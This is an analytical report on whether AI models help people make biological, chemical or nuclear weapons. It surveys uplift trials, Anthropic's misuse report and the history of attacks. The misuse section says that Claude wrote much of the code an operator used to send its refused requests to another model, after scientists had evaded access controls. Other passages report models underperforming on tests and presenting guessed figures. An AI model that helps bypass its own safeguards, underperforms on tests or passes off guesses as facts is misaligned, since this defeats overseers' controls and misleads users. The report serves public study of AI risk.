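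If the warnings were meant to win the public's trust, they have failed. *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites a CNBC poll in which most Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust leading figures in AI to act responsibly. It also cites a Pew survey showing that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Investors and governments may still be more receptive to the warnings than the public is.

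### Two accusations with opposite remedies

Bender's accusation and David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture imply opposite policies. If Sacks is right, legislators should reject the rules the companies request. If Bender is right, they should pass rules on discrimination, surveillance and labour that the companies would rather avoid, and Sacks would probably oppose many of those too.

Facts that support one accusation often weaken the other. Calo points out that Sam Altman signed the extinction statement but also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if regulations there became too burdensome. This fits Bender's account and counts against the claim that OpenAI wanted heavy regulation to keep out competitors. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 fits Sacks's account and counts against the claim that companies talk about catastrophe to avoid new laws.

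Both accusations can still be partly true of the same company. To show this, a critic would have to name a mild law on catastrophic risks that the company welcomed and a strict law on present harms that it fought, and cite its lobbying record on each. Without that evidence, citing Sacks and Bender together gives less reason to disbelieve a warning than it appears to, because their accusations partly conflict.

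## Whether AI helps people make biological weapons: the trials

Amodei's warning depends on the claim that people with an AI model get further with dangerous biology than people with only the internet. Since 2024 several teams have tested this claim, mostly in written exercises and occasionally in the laboratory.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group may use ordinary resources such as search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and the other group may also use AI models. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. The usual measure is the risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 2 means AI doubled the success rate, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference.

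Keeping the control group away from AI takes some effort now that search engines display AI-written answers. In the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI tools on both the control group's devices and the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in that group later said they had occasionally used AI.

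A trial's findings may not apply to people with more or less training than its volunteers. Amodei mainly fears that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons, so many trials recruit novices. Trials with trained biologists measure a different risk, because an expert can often tell when a model's advice is wrong and may need help with only one difficult step.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. In the Hong trial, volunteers tried to produce a virus that doesn't cause disease, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. In a written trial, volunteers draft a plan and specialists mark it against a list of requirements. In both kinds of trial, the markers should not know which volunteers had access to AI. Researchers usually switch off the model's safeguards, because refusals would hide how much the model could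 help.

A stand-in task leaves out much of what an attacker would face. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, whereas an attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. On the other hand, the volunteers worked four hours a day for eight weeks, and a determined attacker could spend years.

### The studies of 2024

In 2024 researchers at RAND had 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, plan imaginary biological attacks with or without AI. Plans made with one AI model scored slightly lower than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with another scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The participants used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the study measured the models and their safeguards together.

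In January 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written questions about creating a biological threat, using a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. These gains weren't statistically significant either, but if the pattern was real, the model helped the experts more than the students.

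*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published by Peppin and colleagues at the end of 2024, argued that anyone who says AI increases the danger needs a sound account of how it would do so and a sound way to test that account. It found that much of the research was speculative or hard to check, and concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk. That conclusion was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it doesn't settle whether later models are dangerous. The paper's standard for a good test is still useful for judging them.

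### Questions that AI answers better than virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology, often with images. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, developed it with the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Each question lists several statements, and the candidate has to pick out all the true ones. Virologists, who could use any resource except AI and help from colleagues, averaged 22%. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of them on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a much newer model, that it scored 58%.

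The all-or-nothing marking magnifies the gap between the model's score and the virologists'. Suppose each question has six statements and errors are independent. A virologist who judges 78% of statements correctly gets all six right about 22% of the time, while a model that judges 91% correctly does so about 57% of the time. The model in this example makes fewer than half as many errors as the virologist, but its score, about two and a half times as high, overstates how much more virology it knows.

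AI still trails experts on some tests. On ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8%, against 54% for experts. Scores also tend to fall as tasks become more like real projects. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on choosing specialised biology software. Many scored around 80% when the question named a function, but all seven did worse when it described a realistic project. Most could not operate the software reliably.

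A model that answers well may still be of little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 novices and eight sets of tasks, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. Ten of the novices had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and they typically did one long computer task each.

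Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself more than tripled, from about 5% to over 17%. This is a large effect, but most of the answers were still wrong.

On three of the four tests that experts also took, novices with AI outscored the experts, who had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. AI did not improve results on a long virology design assignment, but Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key published paper, which left AI less to add. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

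### 153 novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues used the same generation of AI models as Zhang, so their results show how much of the help Zhang measured on a computer carries over to laboratory work. Their 153 volunteers were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. Each volunteer worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The volunteers received safety training but no instruction in biology, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

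The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the harmless virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Kept cells alive, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Kept cells alive, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

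Slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it. More AI users succeeded at keeping cells alive, and they did so about six days sooner on average. But this difference in success rates is statistically significant only when excluding the 25 people who dropped out or missed more than four sessions, and it was one of many outcomes the researchers tested.

AI users also got further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of AI users than of other participants succeeded. These results depend on each other, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. Still, they suggest that AI helped people get started, which could matter for someone with more than eight weeks to work.

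An earlier, much smaller trial had a similar result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done wet-lab work. They had to insert a gene into bacteria and get them to produce a small protein. The AI users did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With two groups of five, even five successes against two would not have been significant.

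### What an interval that includes 1 means

Only nine people in the Hong trial completed the core tasks, so a few more completions could have changed the main result. If three more AI users had finished, the completion rate would have been 9.1% with AI and 6.6% without it.

Hong and colleagues therefore decided, after the trial, to combine the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between reducing success by about a quarter and multiplying it by just over two and a half.

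Because the range includes 1, the trial doesn't rule out that AI made no difference, but it doesn't rule out a doubling either. "No significant uplift" is therefore a correct report of the result, but "no uplift" is not, because the trial didn't show that AI had no effect. The same calculation puts the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%.

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. But the tasks were much harder than they and the specialists they consulted had expected. By their own calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

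If AI had doubled the odds of completion, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group by a standard formula, four times as many as Hong had. Recruiting 600 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work would be very expensive, which is one reason nobody has settled the question.

The trial gives some reassurance that AI did not have a large effect. If mid-2025 AI models had made novices five times as likely to succeed at typical tasks, the trial would almost certainly have had different results.

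### Why good answers don't always work at the bench

Biologists often attribute the gap between written tests and laboratory results to tacit knowledge, skill gained through experience that is hard to put into words, such as steady hands or the ability to recognize unhealthy cells. A chatbot can describe these skills, but a description may not be enough. Both groups in the Hong trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique.

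In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. A novice can learn to measure small volumes of liquid in days with a teacher or in weeks alone, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They say that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

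In the Hong trial, more than half of the people who had only the internet learned to keep cells alive, which researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But only 6% of all the volunteers completed the three core tasks, even with materials and equipment supplied. The basic skills may be easy enough to learn individually but difficult to combine.

AI users also failed for reasons other than poor manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the volunteers' notebooks and conversations with AI. One task required the volunteers to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set before doing any practical work, which a model could in principle do by itself. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 AI users as requesting the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination,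 and 4 more used the wrong method.

That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did. Their success rate at the practical stage was up to 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied. If a better model had steered all 60 to the right choice and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That is probably an overestimate, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Practical skill also mattered, since 17 of the 29 failed after choosing correctly.

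Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. SecureBio has an interest here because it develops biosecurity tests that AI companies use. Its reanalysis is still useful because it identifies a particular error and checks whether newer models repeat it.

Novices may also be unable to tell good advice from bad. In the Hong trial, the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users came to think it less useful, while people in the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them and thought more highly of it than the users did.

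Robots could weaken the barrier by doing practical work that a person would have to practise. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers had an AI model write instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, and the robot succeeded in all three attempts. They ran each script, showed the model any error messages and let it correct the script. The procedure was routine, the laboratory was supervised, and an attacker would need access to such a robot.

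AI can also improve a procedure that trained people already know. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a method for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. This was a demonstration, not an uplift trial, so it doesn't show how much better a person does with AI than without it. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) similarly states that its test of planning such work does not directly measure whether AI improves results at the bench, because its simulator cannot reproduce every variation in materials and handling.

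When a project has many steps, people who warn of the danger and sceptics can both cite accurate figures from the same evidence. Suppose three steps depend on knowledge and three on practical skill, and a novice has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The novice completes the whole project 1.6% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each knowledge step to 90% but doesn't help with the practical ones, the novice completes it 9.1% of the time. That is almost a sixfold increase, but the novice still fails about ten times out of eleven.

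### What trained biologists gain

Experts already have much of the practical skill that novices lack, so they should find it easier to use better advice in the lab. No one appears to have published a wet-lab trial that measures how much AI helps experts. The evidence comes from written plans, and Anthropic produced most of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a trial for only Anthropic, which gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 was eighteen months old by then.

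In 2026 Anthropic published a more demanding trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Scientists had already published the method. Markers used a 96-point list that included 18 critical failures, each enough to make the procedure fail.

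| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Secondary accounts report average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Twenty-eight people took part, including those who used Opus 4.6. Some secondary accounts report 33 biologists because they include the five runs in which the model worked alone. The Opus 4.5 figures come from an earlier trial with its own control group and an extra day for the task.

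Nobody produced a procedure that would have worked. The best had two critical failures, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be notable. A procedure with four fatal errors fails just as surely as one with eight. The difference could still matter in a laboratory, though the trial did not measure this, because a persistent biologist can find and correct errors one at a time, and having fewer to find saves months of work.

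Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Outside experts found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights that only a world-leading expert could give. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. These specialists built largely feasible scenarios with the model, but Anthropic acknowledges that experts can find credible routes to catastrophe without it.

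Anthropic still concluded that Claude Mythos 5, the next major version, could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Biologists who had tested both versions rated Claude Mythos 5.1 the same as Mythos 5 or lower, according to Anthropic. They found that its plans were too optimistic, that it rarely produced new ideas and that it sometimes gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew the subject caught these errors, while others carried them forward. This could explain why AI sometimes helps experts more than novices, as it seemed to in OpenAI's 2024 trial.

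One exercise with Mythos 5.1 suggests that AI can substitute for some expertise. Five biologists, each working with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher on average than the three with general microbiologists. But the markers couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. The exercise had no group without AI to test that claim, and five teams are too few to support a general conclusion.

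### Criticisms of the companies' tests

The most obvious weakness is the small groups. The control group in the Mythos Preview trial had only six people, so one unusually good or bad plan could noticeably change its average. Only three chemists rated Mythos 5.1's help with chemical weapons. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0, so an average of their ratings would mean little.

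Some of the exercises that companies call uplift trials have no control group. In one, all ten biologists who planned a catastrophe had Mythos Preview, so the markers could give an informed opinion about how much the model had contributed to each plan but could not measure it.

The results can also depend on the comparison a company chooses. Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. This is a sensible way to judge how far AI as a whole has raised the danger, but it is less useful for judging the effect of releasing one more model, since an attacker may already have others that are nearly as good.

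Anthropic sets the thresholds, decides when a model has passed them and then sells the model. Outside experts did much of the marking. For Mythos 5.1, outside organisations examined some risks, but Anthropic published no independent assessment of the biological and chemical ones. Its financial interests could favour either alarming results, which might frighten legislators, or reassuring ones, which would help it launch a product. The published results are mixed, which fits neither motive especially well.

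The tests may also understate what a model can do. Anthropic says even the version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards occasionally refused a task or performed below its ability, and its other weaknesses may have been worse than in the version customers use. A biologist with 16 hours and no particular skill with AI may get less from a model than an attacker who spends months learning to use it.

As a precaution, Anthropic protects its recent models as if they could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. The company can't rule this danger out, but it writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has passed that threshold. No trial has shown that someone with basic training could make such a weapon with a model's help.

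### Old models and partial quotations

People worried about the risk respond to the laboratory results by arguing that the models tested are out of date. The Hong trial, which ended in August 2025 and appeared in February 2026, tested models that AI companies have since replaced several times. One of the trial's authors acknowledges in METR's commentary that in-depth studies like this often don't fit into companies' release schedules. Hong and colleagues also say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

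The reply is fair, but it would apply to any careful trial, because the next model will always be released before the trial is finished. It is persuasive only if there is evidence that newer models help more. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis is some evidence of that, and so is the drop in critical failures with Mythos Preview. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are evidence against it, since they rose only from 57% with Mythos Preview to 58% with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic changed how it ran the test in between, but says the change made little difference.

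Those who warn of the danger usually quote the comparison with virologists. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, went further, writing that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They published before the Hong results, which make that claim hard to defend for novices using the models of 2025. People who repeat it now should mention that only 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, working with a harmless virus in a laboratory provided for them.

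Sceptics can quote only the 5.2% against 6.6% result from the same trial, leaving out how likely the trial was to miss a real effect and that AI users progressed further. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary from the organisation that ran the trial, reports both the lack of a significant advantage on the most demanding measure and a positive trend across the smaller steps.

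Amodei's mid-2025 figure, a doubling or tripling of the likelihood of success, also needs careful interpretation. The Anthropic trial listed by the Future of Life Institute that July scored written plans. For novices doing laboratory work that summer, the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with a doubling on a typical task but makes a tripling unlikely. We have no comparable figure for experts doing laboratory work.

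## Reported misuse, chemical weapons and past attacks

Trials measure what people can do with AI when researchers ask them to try, so they can't show whether anyone else is using AI to work on a weapon. AI companies have some evidence on this because they can see what many of their users ask. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases from biology. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published such evidence before.

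### Five cases from Anthropic's records

In each case, people had evaded controls that block access to Claude from certain countries. Anthropic described them as working scientists but did not name them, their institutions or the countries.

| Research | Claude models used | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more harmful | Not named | A filter blocked the application, but Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs |
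| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Filters confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Opus 5 | The model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of animal venoms, meant for painkillers and other drugs | Not named | The work went ahead largely unimpeded until Anthropic closed the account |
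| Redesign of toxins under a national research programme | Not named | The work went ahead largely unimpeded until Anthropic closed the account |

Several headlines said that Anthropic had blocked the research, but its filters stopped only the chikungunya application outright. The operator of the platform that the virologists used regained access within days of a ban. The operator also arranged for another company's model to receive the requests that Claude would refuse, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not name the other model or say whether it answered.

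In the venom and toxin cases, the filters worked as Anthropic had designed them. They are meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these scientists were studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably tell whether a user aims to make a medicine or a poison, and that the company can safely offer such abilities only to users it has vetted.

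The cases don't show what the most powerful models would add. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that none of the scientists used Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. The scientists also had training, and those in the bird-flu case probably had samples of the virus, so the cases are little help in judging whether AI will enable untrained people to make weapons, which is Amodei's main fear.

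Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm. It treats the cases as evidence of dual-use research by institutions tied to hostile states, "not of the imminence of biological threats". It searched 30 days of activity linked to such institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Some journalists left out these qualifications. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 efforts as potentially concerning. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* exaggerated Anthropic's warning by reporting that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not claimed.

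### Weapons work or ordinary science?

Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, reviewed the report before its release. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him as calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic did not go that far. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing such work.

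Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it was impossible to tell from the report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The American military also studies infectious diseases, to protect its troops. Another biosecurity expert, who asked not to be named, said the cases could involve legitimate researchers who wanted the same AI help as their colleagues in America and Europe.

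Although Koblentz agreed that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, the scientists' evasion of Anthropic's controls is weak evidence of one. A vaccine researcher in a blocked country would also have to hide their location to use Claude. One researcher asked Claude to keep the identities of toxins vague in progress reports, which is more unusual, though scientists also guard unpublished work from competitors.

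Anthropic adds that scientists may not know the purpose of their own research. The Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of people, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A respectable research proposal is therefore not proof of innocence, but treating it as a sign of guilt would be a mistake, because then nothing a scientist wrote could count in their favour.

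### What checking the cases would take

In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Ortutay noted that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn and that the report came out two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

The report's timing is weak evidence of a publicity campaign, because it was Anthropic's third report on misuse since March 2025. Its contents give more reason to consider Anthropic's own interests. Anthropic also used the report to accuse seven Chinese AI developers of covertly copying Claude's abilities, and restricting advanced biology to vetted users would suit a company that keeps its models closed. But a company about to sell shares gains little by revealing that an operator it had banned was back within days.

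To settle the matter, independent reviewers would need confidential access to the complete conversations and account records. Virologists among them could judge whether the research was unusual for its field and how much Claude had contributed. Publishing the conversations would be unwise because some may contain dangerous information, and Anthropic says that identifying the scientists could expose them to harm.

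Koblentz would also want to know what the researchers had published, who funded them, what their institutions were connected to and whether the country had an active weapons programme. Perhaps only intelligence agencies can answer the last question. Reviewers would also need to see the other research efforts, because Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Weber and another former official, Susan Monarez, read the report in advance. That was enough to judge whether it was plausible, but not whether the company had selected and described its evidence fairly.

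Anthropic has allowed closer examination of a different risk, that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. It gave METR unpublished material supporting its argument that this risk was very low. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that argument. Outsiders can therefore examine unpublished evidence and still disagree with the company in public.

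### Forty thousand poisons on a computer

Chemical weapons raise some of the same problems. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to design medicines, reported changing their program's scoring to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours the program proposed about 40,000 molecules, including VX, one of the deadliest known nerve agents, and new molecules it predicted would be even more toxic. The team had done the work for an arms-control conference. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, an account of the conference's discussions, calls such developments a "wake-up call".

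Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a medical program but did not show that the molecules were poisonous.

To turn a molecule on the list into a weapon, someone would have to work out how to make it, obtain the ingredients, avoid being poisoned, produce enough of it, keep it from breaking down and deliver it to the victims. The program did none of this. Terrorists also don't lack ideas for poisons, since the public has known about nerve agents for decades.

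A government might have more use for the list, because it can hire chemists and build factories, and a new agent might escape existing controls. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* distinguishes between ordinary people, committed groups with some equipment, and states. It warns that withholding data might not stop a state, which could reproduce the data and models itself. In the hands of a small group, a chatbot that helped with the practical steps would probably be more dangerous than a program that proposed another 40,000 molecules.

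There is less evidence about that kind of help for chemical weapons than for biological ones. Only three chemists rated the help that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 gave, and they disagreed. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had assisted with chemical weapons development in testing, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). This shows that a model may comply with such a request, but not that its help would make an attack more likely to succeed.

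*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy percent thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They were mainly concerned about biological threats that could cause a pandemic, not chemical attacks.

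Terrorists and insurgents have nevertheless used chemical agents far more often than biological ones. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), a University of Maryland report funded by the US Defense Department, counts 284 attacks and attempted attacks with CBRN agents between 1990 and 2024. Of these, 83.5% involved a chemical agent and 9.9% a biological one. At least 43% took place during insurgencies, and insurgents' use of chemical weapons has become more sophisticated over the past 40 years. The 284 incidents caused 546 known deaths in total. The frequency of chemical attacks is compatible with the experts' ranking if the experts were thinking about how many people an attack could kill.

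Binder also found 12 individual criminals whose attacks with CBRN agents each killed at least five people. Only one is known to have had an advanced education. People can evidently kill this way without much expertise, so AI advice may make less difference to crude poisonings than to attacks with nerve agents, which are harder to make.

### Three attacks from before AI

In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh at a commune in Oregon contaminated food with salmonella at ten restaurants in a nearby town. They wanted to win a county election by keeping other voters at home. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) reports that 751 people fell ill and none died. A nurse led the work. Investigators first blamed poor food handling, and when a congressman publicly accused the commune months later, his critics called him paranoid.

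The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons but failed, even though a senior member had trained in virology. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who led a study of the cult, thought chemical weapons had been easier for it because trained people can follow a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria, by contrast, takes "a hands-on feel".

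In 2001 someone sent letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax for the army. He had the training, equipment and material that Aum lacked.

Sceptics take these cases as evidence that biological weapons are hard to make. Rosenau (2001) argued in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that if a group with so much money and motivation failed, mass-casualty bioterrorism may be much harder than many had alleged. Binder finds that sophisticated biological attacks are extremely uncommon and that only criminals with inside access have attempted them. Would-be attackers can also turn to easier weapons. Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 CBRN plots, 12 of which led to plots with conventional weapons.

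People who fear AI's effects can accept all these facts. Aum had the motive but lacked the skill, which they expect AI to supply. Whether AI would have made Aum's biological programme succeed depends on why it failed. A model might have corrected the cult's scientific mistakes, but if Danzig is right that growing bacteria takes a feel for the work, the cult would have needed more than good advice. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out that there are very few cases to learn from, which is why both sides rely so heavily on this one.

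Brent and McKelvey make a different argument against the importance of hands-on experience, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complicated chemical work to build a bomb. His success is a reason to worry about determined amateurs. But he was making an explosive, so by Danzig's distinction the case is better evidence about chemical weapons than about living organisms.

### Why 0.02% says little about a pandemic

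In *Bioterrorism*, Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022) found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, or 0.02% of all recorded terrorist attacks. The attacks killed nine people and injured 806. *Going Viral*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, counts 38 such attacks among more than 200,000 and also puts the share at 0.02%. Both counts come from the Global Terrorism Database, so the second does little to confirm the first.

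The true number may be higher, because a deliberate outbreak can look natural. If the Rajneeshees had not confessed, the largest biological attack in American history might still be attributed to poor hygiene. The number also depends on definitions, and *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates for biological crime and terrorism that range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year.

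More seriously, even a perfect count of attacks would not measure how many people each one killed. If one more attack had released a contagious virus and killed five million people, there would be 39 biological attacks instead of 38, and their share of all attacks would still be 0.02%.

The absence of any such attack so far is also weaker evidence than it seems. The table shows how likely fifty years without an attack would be if the chance of one were the same every year.

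| Yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack | Chance of none in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 5% | 8% |

Fifty years without a catastrophic biological attack are good evidence against a yearly chance of 5%, but they do little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. If an attack would kill five million people, a yearly chance of 0.1% means an average of 5,000 deaths a year, and 1% means 50,000. Both averages far exceed the nine deaths that terrorists caused with biological agents in half a century.

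Nearly all past attacks happened before capable models existed, so they would also be a poor guide if AI has changed what attackers can do. But we can't conclude from this that the danger is large. The absence of a catastrophe so far is just as compatible with a yearly chance of one in a million, and anyone could use the same argument to defend a fear of almost any disaster that has never happened.

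*Going Viral* argues that most terrorist groups have good reason to avoid contagious weapons, which might kill their own supporters. The exceptions are groups that want to kill indiscriminately, such as R.I.S.E., a 1970s Chicago group that hoped to wipe out most of humanity and repopulate the earth with environmentalists. The article predicts that bioterrorism will remain rare but says new technology could increase the threat.

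The 0.02% figure doesn't apply to governments, because the database covers only terrorists. Turner and colleagues cite estimates that Japan's biological warfare unit may have caused from tens of thousands to 400,000 casualties in China during the Second World War. If any of the scientists in Anthropic's report were working on weapons, a state programme like Japan's would be a closer comparison than the Rajneeshees.

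Base rates are more useful for forecasting chemical attacks than engineered pandemics. Binder's figures imply about 237 chemical attacks since 1990, and a chemical doesn't multiply after its release, so the next attack will probably be similar in scale to earlier ones. A forecast of an engineered pandemic has to depend much more on judgements about who could make the weapon and who would want to. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, experts' estimates and the rates of comparable events to turn the results of AI tests into estimates of risk. Critics can see which of the model's assumptions they disagree with, but its results can be no more reliable than the experts' estimates it uses.

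## Nuclear weapons: launch decisions and bomb-making

AI could contribute to a nuclear explosion in two unrelated ways. A government that has nuclear weapons could let AI influence its decision to use them, or someone without a bomb could use a chatbot's advice to build one.

### From a warning to an order

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take less than fifteen minutes. In the United States, a warning would lead to a decision roughly as follows:

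1. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and some minutes later ground radar detects the missiles themselves.
2. Officers at warning centres compare the reports and judge whether the attack is real.
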